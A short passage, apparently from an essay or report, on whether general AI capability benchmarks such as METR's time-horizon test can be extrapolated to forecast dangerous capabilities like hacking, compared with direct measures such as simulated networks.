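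The argument for extrapolating anyway is that forecasters need some basis for their predictions. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People relying on unaided judgment forecast Cybench results poorly in AI Digest's survey, and using a general rating to make forecasts reduced the error in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest.

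That argument is strongest where nobody has a direct measure of the danger. For hacking, evaluators already have simulated networks and a time horizon based on security tasks, so a computer-use score would help only if it improved on forecasts that use those measures.
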